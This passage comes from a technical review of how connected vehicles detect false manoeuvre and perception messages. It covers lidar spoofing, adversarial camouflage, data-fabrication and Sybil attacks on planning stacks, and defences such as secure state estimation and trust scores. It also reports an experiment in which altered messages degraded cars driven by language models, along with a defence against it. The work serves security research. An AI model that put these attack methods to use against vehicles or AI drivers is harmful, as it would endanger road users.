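2. It works out which areas other vehicles are hiding from its sensors, and discards messages from there too.
3. It looks for a detected vehicle within two metres of each remaining claimed position.
4. If it finds none, it raises an alarm.

In simulated traffic in Luxembourg, where 5% of vehicles attacked, this check raised no false alarms. Its best F1 score was 0.914, which with perfect precision means it caught 84% of the false messages. It reached this score with a narrow forward sensor cone of 35 metres and every honest vehicle taking part. F2MD caught slightly more false messages in the same simulations because any vehicle in radio range can check a message's content, but at best little more than 40% of its alarms were correct.

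The perfect precision is probably due in large part to the simulation. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues leave tests with realistic sensor noise and positioning errors to future work. They also note that satellite positions can be off by one to five metres among tall buildings. The larger of these errors exceed the tolerance, so an honest car in a narrow city street could fail the check.

Later the same year, Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of local misbehavior detection algorithm on embedded devices*, ran the check on inexpensive hardware with a real lidar. One Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, sent the SixPack v2 messages, another received them, and a separate board processed the lidar data. The check flagged false positions within lidar range, which shows that it can run in real time on such hardware. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm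 rates.

This version matches each message to the nearest detected object. That could be a weakness in dense traffic, because a false position close to another real car would pass the check.

A sensor check defeats SixPack v2 because the attack misstates where the car is now. If the reported car brakes at 8 m/s² and the real one keeps its speed, the two positions are two metres apart after 0.7 seconds, after which the receiver's sensors contradict the message. A false plan can come with an accurate current position. If a real car behind a real truck requests a gap that it will not use, the request passes both the sensor check and the motive comparison.

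If an attacker sends exactly what an honest car in its place would send, no comparison made at that moment can detect the lie. Any rule that uses only the message and the scene will flag both cars equally often, so a check with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 1% of such attackers.

This disguise limits the attacker, who needs a real car in the right place, has to wait for a suitable truck, and can request only manoeuvres that an honest driver might want. The disguise doesn't work with a ghost vehicle or a request for an absurd manoeuvre.

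### Watching whether the sender keeps its promise

An honest car and a careful liar differ only in what they do after the agreement, so the obvious response is to keep comparing the sender's movement with its plan. ETSI already treats status messages as implicit acknowledgements of an agreement, and it has vehicles announce their own deviations by sending updated trajectories.

How much this helps depends on who moves first. If A asks for a gap and B accepts, A can wait for the gap to open before changing lanes. If B only pretended to agree, A sees no gap, stays in its lane and loses a few seconds. Even a fairly coarse test is enough. If B brakes at 0.83 m/s², as in the earlier example, after 2.2 seconds it is two metres behind where it would have been without braking.

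B is in a worse position because it has to act before A does. B and any driver behind it finish braking long before B can tell that A isn't coming. Monitoring can't undo the braking, but it lets B return to its old speed earlier and avoid trusting A again.

In Bapp and colleagues' head-on scenario, monitoring would expose the false agreement only once the automated car is already entering the opposite lane.

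Honest cars can also depart from their broadcast plans. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* notes that a plan can become inaccurate when the sender replans or is disturbed. As a rough calculation, suppose that one sender in 10,000 is an attacker who never makes the lane change it asked for, and that honest cars fail to make theirs 21% of the time, as in the simulation with dense traffic and shared plans. Each missed lane change then multiplies the odds of an attack by almost five, so B would need to see the same sender miss six in a row before an attack became the more likely explanation. At the 59% failure rate for constant-speed forecasts in dense traffic, B would need to see 18.

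B will rarely negotiate with the same stranger six times, and the stranger's certificate may change between negotiations. Only a body that collects reports from many vehicles and can link a sender's certificates, such as the misbehaviour authority, could count six negotiations by the same sender.

ETSI suggests that a manoeuvre message should state whether a human or software is driving, so that the partner can judge how likely the sender is to follow its plan. An automated vehicle normally follows its planned route, while a human may change their mind or make a mistake. B could allow human drivers more deviation, but the sender reports who is driving, so an attacker would claim to have a human driver to get the larger allowance.

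B also has to decide which plan to hold A to. ETSI's design lets vehicles make small changes to their trajectories, and only bigger changes may call for a new request. An attacker can exploit this much as SixPack v2 exploits consistency checks. If A sends ten plans per second and postpones its lane change by a tenth of a second in each, the lane change never gets any closer. For a lane change lasting 3.5 seconds, A's planned position at any given moment shifts sideways by only about ten centimetres from one plan to the next, so no single update looks suspicious. B should therefore compare A's movement with the plan it agreed to, even though honest cars will also drift away from theirs.

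Plans that consist of limits make the comparison easier. One of the test-track messages from Wang and colleagues committed the car to a speed between 12.8 and 13.8 m/s for ten seconds, so driving at 14.5 m/s would plainly break that commitment. The researchers took the limits from repeated runs by the same driver. Narrow limits expose a liar quickly, but they also flag an honest driver who drives slightly differently from usual.

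### Senders the receiver cannot see

All of this assumes that B can watch A. ETSI's implicit acknowledgements help catch faults and honest changes of plan, but an insider can also report a lane change it never made, so B needs its own measurements.

Trucks and bends can block such measurements. A truck 2.55 metres wide and 20 metres ahead of a sensor hides a strip about 7.7 metres wide, or roughly two lanes, at a distance of 60 metres. The check by Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues skips messages from hidden areas, which avoids false accusations but lets attackers there go unnoticed. They name this as a cause of the missed attacks in their simulations. The embedded version likewise marks messages from beyond lidar range as not verifiable.

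A simulated sensor range of 35 metres would not have covered the 40 metres between A and B in the lane-change example. Long-range radar reaches much further ahead, but A needs its rear-facing sensors to watch B open the gap, and these are often weaker.

Roadside sensors can fill some of these gaps. Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm*, ran the same comparison on traffic lights with cameras instead of on cars, in the same simulated part of Luxembourg. With all 43 traffic lights participating and a view of 100 metres around each, the check again raised no false alarms. Its best median F1 score was 0.941, which corresponds to catching about 89% of the false messages. Reducing the view to 50 metres made little difference, but at 25 metres the check missed more false messages.

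The simulation assumed that nothing blocked the cameras' views, but a tall bus could do so at a real junction. The researchers also point out that the equipment is expensive and hard to justify on quiet roads. Motorways, where the simulated lane changes take place, have no traffic lights to carry the cameras, so road operators would have to install them on gantries or masts.

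## What becomes of the comparison when the planner has been fooled?

A planner check works only if the receiving car, B, has a roughly accurate picture of the road. Monteuuis and colleagues point out that it may not. A car's V2X software treats its sensor data as trustworthy, but researchers have caused planning stacks to make wrong forecasts by attacking the perception software that supplies them. If an attacker does this to B, it can no longer use its own stack's prediction to test the manoeuvre in A's message.

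B accepts A's plan because it matches B's forecast, and relies on the forecast because it trusts the data behind it. If an attacker can influence both the message and the data, a match shows only that the attacker made them consistent. A second forecast made from the same data would match as well.

Monteuuis and colleagues also describe the converse, in which a fooled planner sends out false manoeuvres. They call the person who fools it an indirect attacker, because the attack reaches the message through the sender's sensors and planning stack. Suppose somebody at the roadside makes A's lidar detect a truck that does not exist. A asks B for a gap in good faith and signs the request with a valid certificate. B's camera shows an empty road ahead of A, so B finds no reason for the request in the motive comparison and doubts an honest car. If B reports A, the misbehaviour authority may revoke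 A's certificates, which does not affect the attacker, who has none.

Forged satellite signals can have a similar effect, because A's manoeuvre messages would start from a false position.

### Four cases

In the table, a plan is true if the sender will carry it out as described, whatever its reason for the plan.

| | B's planner is sound | B's planner is fooled |
|---|---|---|
| A's plan is true | They usually agree, with some false alarms over surprising plans | They may disagree, and B rejects an honest plan |
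| A's plan is false | They usually disagree, and B doubts the plan | They agree if the attacker has matched the two errors, and B accepts a false plan with added confidence |

B's error affects the comparison only if it concerns A or the piece of road that A wants to use. A ghost vehicle 200 metres behind B does not change B's forecast for A. For B to accept a false plan, its error must also match the error in the plan. If the two are unrelated, B will probably still reject the plan, although for the wrong reason.

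Rejecting an honest request usually does little harm, since A stays behind the truck a while longer, but rejecting an honest announcement can do much more. For example, A might announce that it will swerve into B's lane to avoid a stationary car that an attacker has removed from B's lidar data. B forecasts that A will drive straight on, so it discounts the warning. Shared plans are most useful when the receiver's own sensors have missed something, and a car that always trusted its planner over the message would lose that benefit.

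*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack meant to get honest cars rejected, in a system where cars share what their sensors detect, not what they plan. The attacker places a specially shaped object where it returns misleading lidar echoes towards one car. Other cars see the object from better angles and agree with each other, so the honest car appears to be sending false data. The attacker needs no laser or precise timing.

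Accepting a false plan is more dangerous. If B accepts smaller gaps or watches the sender less closely once its planner agrees, it is worse off than a car with no check, which would still treat the plan as unconfirmed. In the head-on scenario by Bapp and colleagues, the automated car swerves because it receives a false message that the oncoming car will move aside. If an attacker also made the oncoming car appear to drift towards the verge, the automated car's forecast would support the false message.

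### How false data reaches the planner

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces attacks on the sensors of automated cars back to 2015, when Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues used low-cost laser equipment to add false objects to a lidar's view. The methods have multiplied since then, but *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that different methods produce similar errors in the perception output: false objects, missed objects and objects in the wrong place. An attacker trying to defeat a planner check can also exploit a wrongly classified road user, an error in the car's own position, or movement staged to mislead the car's forecast.

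| Error | How an attacker could cause it | Effect when B checks A's plan |
|---|---|---|
| False object | Laser pulses that imitate lidar echoes | An invented truck gives A a motive for a gap it does not need |
| Missing object | Patterns or laser pulses that hide a car | B offers to move into a space that is occupied |
| Wrong type of road user | A pattern on the car's bodywork | B forecasts A's movement with the wrong model |
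| Wrong position for B itself | Forged satellite signals | A's honest plan appears to be in the wrong place |
| Staged movement | A drives in a misleading way | B expects a lane change that A will not make |

A single false object, such as the truck, can make a suspicious request look sensible in the motive comparison. In the earlier example, staying behind the truck had a much higher cost for A than changing lanes. Without the truck, the cost of staying would fall from 50 to about 10, and A would have no reason to make the request.

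Monteuuis and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Man, Muller and colleagues in which a pattern on a car led the perception software to classify it as a pedestrian. The planning stack then forecast the car's path with a model of how people walk, and the vehicle running the software drove erratically. A planner check built on such a forecast would reject almost any honest motorway plan, because a car at motorway speed can cover 75 metres in three seconds and a pedestrian cannot.

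A changing classification can also leave B with no forecast at all. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this on recorded traffic in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks. They switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking software deleted the car's history and began a new track, which was too short for a forecast. B could not run the forecast comparison on such a car until the new track was long enough.

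A planner can be fooled without an attacker. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, the perception system of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 detected her about six seconds before the collision. It kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown, so neither the forecast nor the planner produced a reasonable way to avoid her.

An error in B's own position moves everything B sees relative to the map, but it doesn't move A's plan. With the standard deviations and threshold from the earlier examples, B will treat every honest plan as suspect if its estimate of its own sideways position is off by more than about 1.5 metres. For a plan three seconds ahead, the error along the road would have to be almost 14 metres. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that a smaller error can also distort the forecast itself. They moved a car's estimate of its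 own position by less than a metre, and in the case they show, the car then forecast that another vehicle would speed up towards it.

Staged movement needs no interference with B's sensors, because everything they measure is real. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacker's car that drives realistically while causing a camera-based automated car to leave its intended route over many planning cycles. It also mentions earlier work in which plausible movement alone led to unsafe outcomes. *DTP-Attack* (2026), which attacks forecasting models directly, notes that false movement data must obey the physics of a real vehicle. A simple plausibility rule will therefore probably not detect a competent attack.

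Staging works well against a forecast that gives several possible futures. The earlier check's threshold for doubting an announced lane change was a forecast probability of 1%. If A drifts towards the lane marking and B's forecast raises the probability to 38%, A's false announcement passes the check easily.

In a check based on several futures, the same threshold protects honest senders fairly well, but an attacker can get a false plan past it quite easily. To get an honest plan rejected, the attacker has to push the probability of the future that matches it below 1%, even if the forecast still gets that future's position right, whereas lifting just one future above 1% is enough to get a false plan accepted.

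### Where the effects fade

A misled sensor does not always mislead the planner. Zhang, Luo and colleagues traced how the error from each published attack passes through perception, tracking, forecasting and planning, and under what conditions it gets through.

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor, is the main obstacle for an attacker. If the attacker removes a car from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. Only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey had been tested against fusion, so the published success rates are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on cars with several kinds of sensor.

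Attacks on tracking and forecasting also have to keep up the error over several frames, because tracking software tolerates a detection that fails for a single frame. In one forecasting attack, misleading the forecast for six frames was much harder than misleading it for one.

Complete driving systems also contain safeguards that test set-ups often leave out. Baidu's open-source system Apollo smooths each detected object's path before forecasting and may make no forecast for an object that is barely moving. In the first physical demonstration of an attack on forecasts, Lou and colleagues (2024) placed objects around a parked car, which made the victim vehicle forecast that the car would pull out. The victim vehicle then braked hard. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo would not have made a forecast for a parked car.

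Apollo also uses its neural forecasting network only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise relies mostly on the lanes. Most of the simulated lane changes take place on a well-marked motorway, so an attack on the network might have no effect there. A forecast based mainly on lanes would be harder to fool but worse at predicting an honest lane change.

To make the victim brake, an attacker needs to fake an object close to the victim's path, and nearby objects are hard to fake because they return many lidar points and fill much of the camera image. Spoofing an object less than five metres from a modern lidar remains difficult. Forecasting can partly help the attacker overcome this, since it can turn a false track at medium range into a collision expected within seconds.

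These limits probably protect a planner check less than they protect the car's own driving. An attacker can make B brake only with an error large enough and close enough to change B's trajectory, but can corrupt the check by shifting the forecast for one vehicle, which could be 40 metres away.

Researchers have tested complete systems, mostly in simulators. *ControlLoc* (2024) used a printed patch to shift where the victim's software placed an object, causing collisions and needless emergency stops in a production-grade simulator. *Natural Adversaries* (2024) found that Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, both misclassified some common roadside objects.

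*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) delayed genuine lidar data in the full Autoware system. The simulated car made an emergency stop for a vehicle that had already passed it. A delay like this could also produce false results in a planner check. If B treats half-second-old lidar data as current, a car travelling 10 m/s slower than B will appear five metres further ahead than it is.

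All of these results concern systems with separate stages. Some newer systems train perception and planning together, and the parts exchange internal numerical features instead of a list of objects. *AD²* (2026) tests such end-to-end systems in closed-loop driving and notes that small disturbances in the sensor data may have disproportionate effects on their behaviour. An end-to-end system might also produce no separate forecast for A, leaving B nothing to compare A's plan with.

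### Half a metre per frame

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) describes the most relevant recent attack, which needs no access to the victim's sensors. It targets cars that combine their own lidar data with data from other connected cars. The attacker is one of those other cars and has a valid identity. It alters the data it shares so that a real car near the victim appears slightly away from its true position.

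Earlier attacks on shared perception invented whole vehicles or removed them, which defences can detect by comparing what different cars report. Moving a real car by half a metre leaves most of its outline where it was. But the error grows at each stage of the planning stack:

1. Over three frames, the attacker shifts the neighbouring car's detected position towards the victim's lane, by at most 0.5 metres per frame.
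2. The tracking software treats the shifts as real movement, and the tracking error reaches about 1.4 metres.
3. The forecast extends this movement into the future and ends up 3 to 5 metres from where it would otherwise be.
4. The victim's planner expects the neighbour to cut in and brakes.

Small shifts have such a large effect because a forecast responds to speed as well as position. At ten frames a second, a car that appears to move sideways by 25 centimetres per frame has an apparent sideways speed of 2.5 m/s. A lane change of 3.5 metres in 3.5 seconds averages only 1 m/s. Even after the tracking software smooths out much of the movement, the rest can look like the start of a lane change.

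Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested the attack on recorded driving scenes with a software pipeline built from widely used research components. They counted a case as dangerous if the forecast brought the neighbour within three metres of the victim. In simulated scenes, this happened in 19% to 50% of cases, depending on the perception model and on what the attacker knew about the forecasting software. In recordings from real vehicles, it happened in 7% to 11%.

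In a closed-loop simulation, where the victim reacted to what it perceived, the victim braked needlessly on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs. On average it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. The researchers also tried the reverse, making a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the victim's lane appear to be out of the way. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst run, it was 0.1 seconds from a collision and could no longer stop safely.

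With their thresholds set to flag 5% of clean cases, three earlier defences detected 4% to 13% of the attacks in the recorded scenes, little better than chance. The researchers' defence, which examines individual objects near the victim's path, detected 58% to 84% in the simulated scenes and about half in the recorded ones.

The attacker needs full knowledge of a perception model similar to the victim's and a suitable car close to the victim. The researchers tested the attack on open-source research software, not commercial systems. They chose a harder problem, in which the cars share internal features of their perception networks. Collective perception messages instead contain finished lists of objects, and the researchers call attacks on shared object lists trivial.

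These tests included no manoeuvre messages, but each version of the attack corresponds to a way a planner check could fail. When the attacker shifts B's forecast of an honest neighbour towards B's lane, the forecast contradicts the neighbour's announcement that it will stay where it is. When the attacker instead shifts the forecast of a vehicle away from B's lane, the forecast supports a false announcement that the vehicle will keep clear.

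Printed patterns can produce a similar illusion without any radio. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed a camouflage for a car body that looks different from different angles. As the victim vehicle drives past, its camera-based software detects the car slightly further towards the victim's lane in each frame, with an average error of 0.52 metres by the third frame. The forecast shifted by about three metres, and the victim braked hard in 55% or 62% of cases, depending on the tracking, forecasting and planning software. The highest success rate, 87.5%, comes from only eight scenes, the same ones the researchers had used to optimise the camouflage.

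A camouflage designed for one detector barely worked on another, at best producing a shift of 0.13 metres. If A and B run the same software, one pattern at the roadside can mislead both, so B can conclude little when A's plan fits B's own forecast. Cars from manufacturers with different detectors are less likely to make the same mistake.

### How much agreement is worth

The value of agreement depends on how often true and false plans agree with the planner. Suppose true plans agree 95% of the time and false ones 5%. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the plan is true by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If B had given the plan a 50% chance of being true, agreement would raise that to 95%.

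Now suppose that, for a share c of the false plans, the attacker also controls the planner's input and makes the two agree every time. The factor becomes

L = a / ((1 − c)b + c),

where a is the share of true plans that agree with the planner and b is the share of false plans that agree by chance. With c at one in five, false plans agree in 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 24% of cases, and L falls to 0.95/0.24, or about 4.

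| False plans with a matching attack on the planner | Factor from agreement | Probability that the plan is true, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 95% |
| 1% | 16 | 94% |
| 5% | 9.7 | 91% |
| 20% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% |

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured a, b or c for manoeuvre messages. The formula also shows that a better forecast can't make up the loss. Even if the check never agreed with a false plan by chance, the factor at c = 20% would rise only from 4.0 to 4.75.

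A planner that fails at random weakens the comparison much less than one whose errors match the message. Suppose that in a fifth of cases B's forecast is useless and agrees with any plan, true or false, only 5% of the time. Agreement then occurs for 77% of true plans and 5% of false ones, so it is about 15 times as likely when the plan is true. B would reject more true plans, but agreement would remain good evidence.

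Disagreement also keeps most of its value when attackers target both channels. With c at 20%, false plans disagree with the planner in 76% of cases and true ones in 5%, so disagreement still multiplies the odds that the plan is false by about 15.

The average covers attackers who differ greatly. An ordinary insider with a modified radio may have no influence over B's sensors, in which case c is zero and agreement keeps its full factor of 19. For an attacker who always corrupts both channels, c is 1 and agreement is no evidence for the plan. The kind of attacker B faces is unknown, and the attackers who would do the most harm are probably also the ones who corrupt both channels.

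### Corrupting the message and the planner together

No one appears to have demonstrated a false manoeuvre message together with a matching attack on the receiver's planner. A suitable test bed may already exist. Gaber and colleagues mention an earlier platform, Simutack, that simulates both sensor and communication attacks and has been used on a platoon of three vehicles.

In the closest experiment, Khan and Hasan (2026, *Cross-Modal Phantom*) inserted a false car or pedestrian 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle in both the camera image and the lidar data of 400 recorded scenes, so that the two sensors agreed. The perception software reported the false object in 85.5% of the scenes, and it reported false cars slightly more often than false pedestrians.

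This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Khan and Hasan edited the recorded data instead of building the infrared projector and lidar spoofer that a real attack would need. They copied their objects from real scenes, so a good detector ought to find them. The experiment shows what happens after an attacker has produced matching signals, but not how often anyone could produce them on a road.

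The physical attack, as described, would be demanding. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the car's sensors and has to estimate how its camera and lidar are aligned. Both false signals must arrive within the same processing cycle, which lasts tens of milliseconds, and the attacker must keep adjusting them as the car moves. Strong sunlight weakens the infrared projection.

A manoeuvre message would add another signal for the attacker to match. If B accepts a sender only when its sensors detect a vehicle within two metres of the claimed position, as in the check by Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues, the attacker has little room for delay, because a false car moving at 30 m/s covers two metres in 67 milliseconds.

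A roadside attacker also has little time. If the equipment works from 100 metres away, a car at 30 m/s is in range for 3.3 seconds before it passes. That may be enough to give the false car two seconds of history and get a request accepted, but a cooperative lane change takes up to eight seconds, so the attacker would have to follow in another vehicle to keep up the illusion throughout.

The cars in the experiments by Zhang, Zhang and Mao and by Ju and colleagues braked without receiving any manoeuvre message, so an attacker who can fool the planner and just wants B to brake gains little from sending one. A false message becomes useful when the attacker wants a manoeuvre that B would make only on another vehicle's promise, such as swerving into the opposite lane.

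An attacker can influence both channels in two much easier ways. An attacker in a real car can announce a lane change and drift towards the marking, which needs no equipment beyond the car's own radio. An insider can use the same radio to send a false plan and false perception data, without aiming anything at B's sensors. Sensor fusion within B will not help if B lets the shared data override what its own sensors detect.

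B can exclude the sender's own messages from its forecast, but that does not stop an insider with several certificates. The insider can send the plan under one identity and the supporting perception data under another, so B would see two apparently unrelated vehicles that agree.

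## Can a vehicle work out whether the message or its own planner is wrong?

When A's plan contradicts B's forecast, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. Suppose A announces that it will stay behind the truck, while B's forecast has A moving into the middle lane. The same contradiction would arise whether A were lying or another car's false perception data had shifted A's apparent position. A rule that uses only the two trajectories has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer.

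B could guess from how often each source goes wrong. At the illustrative rates used earlier, about 99% of disagreements come from honest surprises. If B always believed the message, it would nearly always be right, but it would also accept every lie. To do better, B needs a third source of information on the same question.

### One error among three sources

Suppose several sources report the same quantity, and up to s of them may be wrong and may agree on the same false value. B needs at least s + 1 sources to detect an error, so that at least one sound source contradicts the others. To identify the wrong sources, B needs the sound ones to outnumber them, which takes at least 2s + 1 sources. B can therefore detect one error with two sources, but it needs three to identify one wrong source and five to identify two.

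Suppose A announced a lane change one second ago and should have moved one metre towards the middle lane by now. B's radar and camera each measure how far A has moved, and B counts values within 0.4 metres of each other as agreeing.

| Message | Radar | Camera | Conclusion if at most one source is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | A has not moved as announced |
| 1.0 m | 0.9 m | 0.1 m | The camera is wrong |
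| 1.0 m | 0.1 m | 0.9 m | The radar is wrong |
| 1.0 m | 0.0 m | 2.0 m | None: at least two sources are wrong |

An attacker who controls both the message and the radar could produce values that make B identify the camera as faulty, even though it is the only reliable source of the three.

B must also keep the radar and camera measurements separate. Planning stacks normally merge sensor data before the forecast, which leaves B with only two sources, the message and the merged data.

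The example works only because a second has passed since the announcement. Before A begins to change lanes, radar and camera can confirm where A is and whether there is a truck ahead of it, but they can't measure the lane change. B could make separate forecasts from radar and camera data, but both would come from the same forecasting model, and neither would include A's route. More sensors can therefore confirm the facts around a plan, but A's message is still the only direct source for A's intention.

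### Secure state estimation

Control engineers have studied a similar problem, in which a computer has to work out the state of a moving system although an attacker controls some of its sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe the system by

x(t+1) = F x(t) and y(t) = H x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the state, such as a car's position and speed. F describes how the state changes from one time step to the next, and H describes what each sensor measures. The readings are y, and e is what the attacker adds to them, which can be any number for an attacked sensor and is zero for the rest. The attacker controls at most q sensors, always the same ones, and the computer does not know which.

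Fawzi and colleagues proved that the computer can recover the state after T steps if and only if every nonzero difference z between two states satisfies

|supp(Hz) ∪ supp(HFz) ∪ … ∪ supp(HFᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q,

where supp stands for the set of sensors whose readings differ. In other words, any two possible states must lead to different readings on more than 2q sensors.

A difference on only 2q sensors is not enough to tell two states apart. If q of those sensors give readings that fit one state and the other q give readings that fit the other, the attacker could control either group while the other is accurate. The readings would be identical in both cases.

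The number of attacked sensors must therefore be below half of the total, so a system with three or four sensors can tolerate only one attacked sensor. Almost all systems of this form reach that limit. Waiting longer increases the number of correctable errors only until there are as many time steps as variables in the state, which is two steps for position and speed.

The sources must also give different readings for the states B needs to distinguish. Suppose the camera and the message give A's position, but the radar gives only A's speed. Two states with the same speed and positions five metres apart then produce identical radar readings, however long B watches. Only the camera and the message can distinguish them, so if one of those two gives a false position, B cannot work out which, even though it has three sources.

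*Sparsity in control problems* and related work restate the condition as a requirement that the state remain recoverable after removing any 2q sensors. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) covers the case in which the state is recoverable after removing any q sensors, but not always after removing 2q. The computer can then narrow the state only to a finite list of possibilities, one of which is true. B is in this position when it has two sources for A's location and one may be wrong. It cannot tell which location is correct, but it may be able to drive in a way that is safe for both, as the next section discusses.

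The theorem's assumptions fit a road only partly:

- The computer knows how the system moves, including any control input. B does not know when A's driver will brake or steer, and A's message is supposed to supply just that.
- The equations are linear. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems, but notes that general ones can struggle to meet the exact condition.
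- The measurements contain no noise. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), later work extended the guarantee to noise and modelling errors.
- The attacker keeps the same sensors throughout. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) justifies this by the time it takes to gain control of a sensor. On a road, a laser might disturb the lidar for one second and a printed pattern the camera in the next, and both sensors would then count towards q.
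- The false values can be anything. This is too pessimistic, because B knows that a car cannot jump 20 metres sideways. Fawzi and colleagues mention that such knowledge could narrow down the possible states, but they did not pursue it.

Finding the smallest set of attacked sensors that explains the readings is computationally hard in general, but it is easy for a car with three or five sources because the software can try every combination.

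### Which sources are independent?

The rule counts sources that fail independently. If each of three sources is independently wrong 5% of the time, at least two are wrong together in about 0.7% of cases. If a shared fault also corrupts two of them in another 1% of cases, the risk of a false majority more than doubles, to about 1.7%.

Radar, camera and lidar rely on different physical effects, so a pattern that misleads a camera may not affect a radar. But all three depend on the same clock and on B's estimate of its own position, and heavy rain affects several of them at once. Dependencies between other sources on the road are easier to miss. The table's entries are inferred from how the systems work, because direct measurements of this dependence are lacking.

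| Source | What it can tell B | What it may share with another source |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, radar, lidar | Where A is now | Clock, calibration, B's own position, weather |
| Map | Which lanes exist | The same map data in both cars |
| A's status messages | Where A reports itself to be | The same sender as the plan |
| Other cars' status messages | Where those cars report themselves to be | The same attacker under other certificates |
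| Collective perception messages | Whether others have detected A or the truck | The same attacker, detection software or original report |
| Roadside unit | Where vehicles in its view are | Little, if the unit has its own sensors |

A's status messages are the weakest addition, because an insider who falsifies the plan can falsify them too. The map can rule out an impossible lane, but it does not show vehicles, so it cannot help B find out whether A is moving over.

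Collective perception messages can also turn one report into several. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of V2X Messages*, Su, Jin and Song simulated cars that merge the objects they have detected with objects from other cars' messages, and then broadcast the combined list. An honest car can thus pass on a ghost vehicle it cannot see. If three honest cars do so, B receives four reports that all come from one liar. To count sources properly, B would need to know which car first detected each object and by what sensor.

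### Forged senders and majority votes

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as several senders, using a different pseudonym certificate for each, so every forged message carries a valid signature.

A simple majority vote fails when forged senders outnumber the honest ones that can see the place in question. In the simulated traffic described earlier, a receiving car got messages about the same object from an average of 2.8 connected vehicles, so three forged identities would often be enough. Adding more voters does not help when an attacker can forge identities more easily than more honest vehicles can come into view.

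The attacker can also use false misbehaviour reports to make a car ignore a real vehicle. In the model by Su and colleagues, a car that cannot see an object treats it as a ghost after receiving two or more misbehaviour reports about it. This works in their simulation because they assume that nobody can fake these reports. Without that assumption, an attacker with two identities could make B ignore a real vehicle behind a truck.

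B can make forgery harder by counting only senders that its own sensors have matched to a vehicle. An attacker would then need a real car for each vote, but B would lose the reports from vehicles out of its view, which are the ones it needs most. B can also measure the direction of the radio signals to detect when several supposed cars are transmitting from one place.

Gao and colleagues tested forged senders in their simulation of cars driven by language models. Altered messages alone cut the driving score from 55.94% to 30.31%, as described earlier, and the researchers' defence, called SafeCoop, brought it back to 51.27%, recovering 82% of the loss. The researchers expected forged senders to strengthen the attack, but the score went up instead:

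| Forged senders added to the altered messages | Driving score without defence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.31% |
| 3 | 35.13% |
| 10 | 37.78% |
| 20 | 35.51% |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the additional text gave the language models more computation before they answered. To test this, they added meaningless characters to the input of cars that did not communicate. With 4,096 characters, the score rose from 34.72% to 40.02%. This effect seems specific to language models, and a conventional planner would gain nothing from extra false messages. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that Sybil attacks are harmless.

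With three forged senders, the defence raised the score from 35.13% to 52.62%. A language model that checked only for harmful content reached 49.29%. Adding the comparison with the receiving car's camera raised this to 51.78%, and adding comparisons between senders contributed the last 0.84 points. Comparing senders helped detection more, raising the F1 score from 62% to 67%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a majority comparison is vulnerable to forged senders, so they also compare each message separately with the receiving car's own observations.

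The choice of language model mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an F1 score of 75%, while the small GPT-4.1-nano reached 7%. The checks took between 0.7 and 3.1 seconds, depending on the model. Even the fastest check would have been too slow for the simulated lane changes in which A gives up after half a second without an answer.

### Trust scores that build up over time

A car could also judge a sender by its record. *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning* (Redmill and Srinivasan, 2025), a report for the US Department of Transportation, describes a trust score for cars that share detected objects. Each car also sends the area that its lidar shows to be free. If one car reports a vehicle where another reports free space, their reports conflict.

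The receiving car first compares the senders with one another and then with its own perception. Every sender starts with a score t of 0.7. After an inconsistent report, the score becomes

αt + (1 − α)βt,

where β is a penalty factor below 1, and α sets how much weight the old score keeps. After a consistent report, the penalised value βt gives way to t/β, capped at 0.9. The receiving car permanently excludes a sender whose score falls below 0.5.

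With illustrative values of 0.5 for α and 0.9 for β, each inconsistent report lowers the score by 5%. A new sender is excluded after seven such reports, and one that has built up the maximum score of 0.9 is excluded after twelve. An attacker can therefore delay its exclusion somewhat by behaving well first.

Redmill and Srinivasan tested the method at a simulated T-junction with two honest connected cars, an attacker and an ordinary car without a radio. In one scenario, the attacker reported a false vehicle behind the ordinary car, where the receiving car could not see it. The false vehicle then appeared to turn left, which would make the receiving car brake. The first contradiction appeared about 6.3 seconds into the run, and the receiving car excluded the attacker at about 7 seconds. In a run with the threshold lowered to 0.3, the ordinary car temporarily blocked an honest car's view, and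 the attacker's score recovered until the other honest car arrived.

In the other scenario, the attacker misreported its own position by 0.40 to 0.45 metres along each axis and its heading by up to 10 degrees, which shifted every object it reported. Only the comparison with the receiving car's own view exposed this; the comparison between senders did not. Errors below 0.4 metres and 10 degrees usually went unnoticed.

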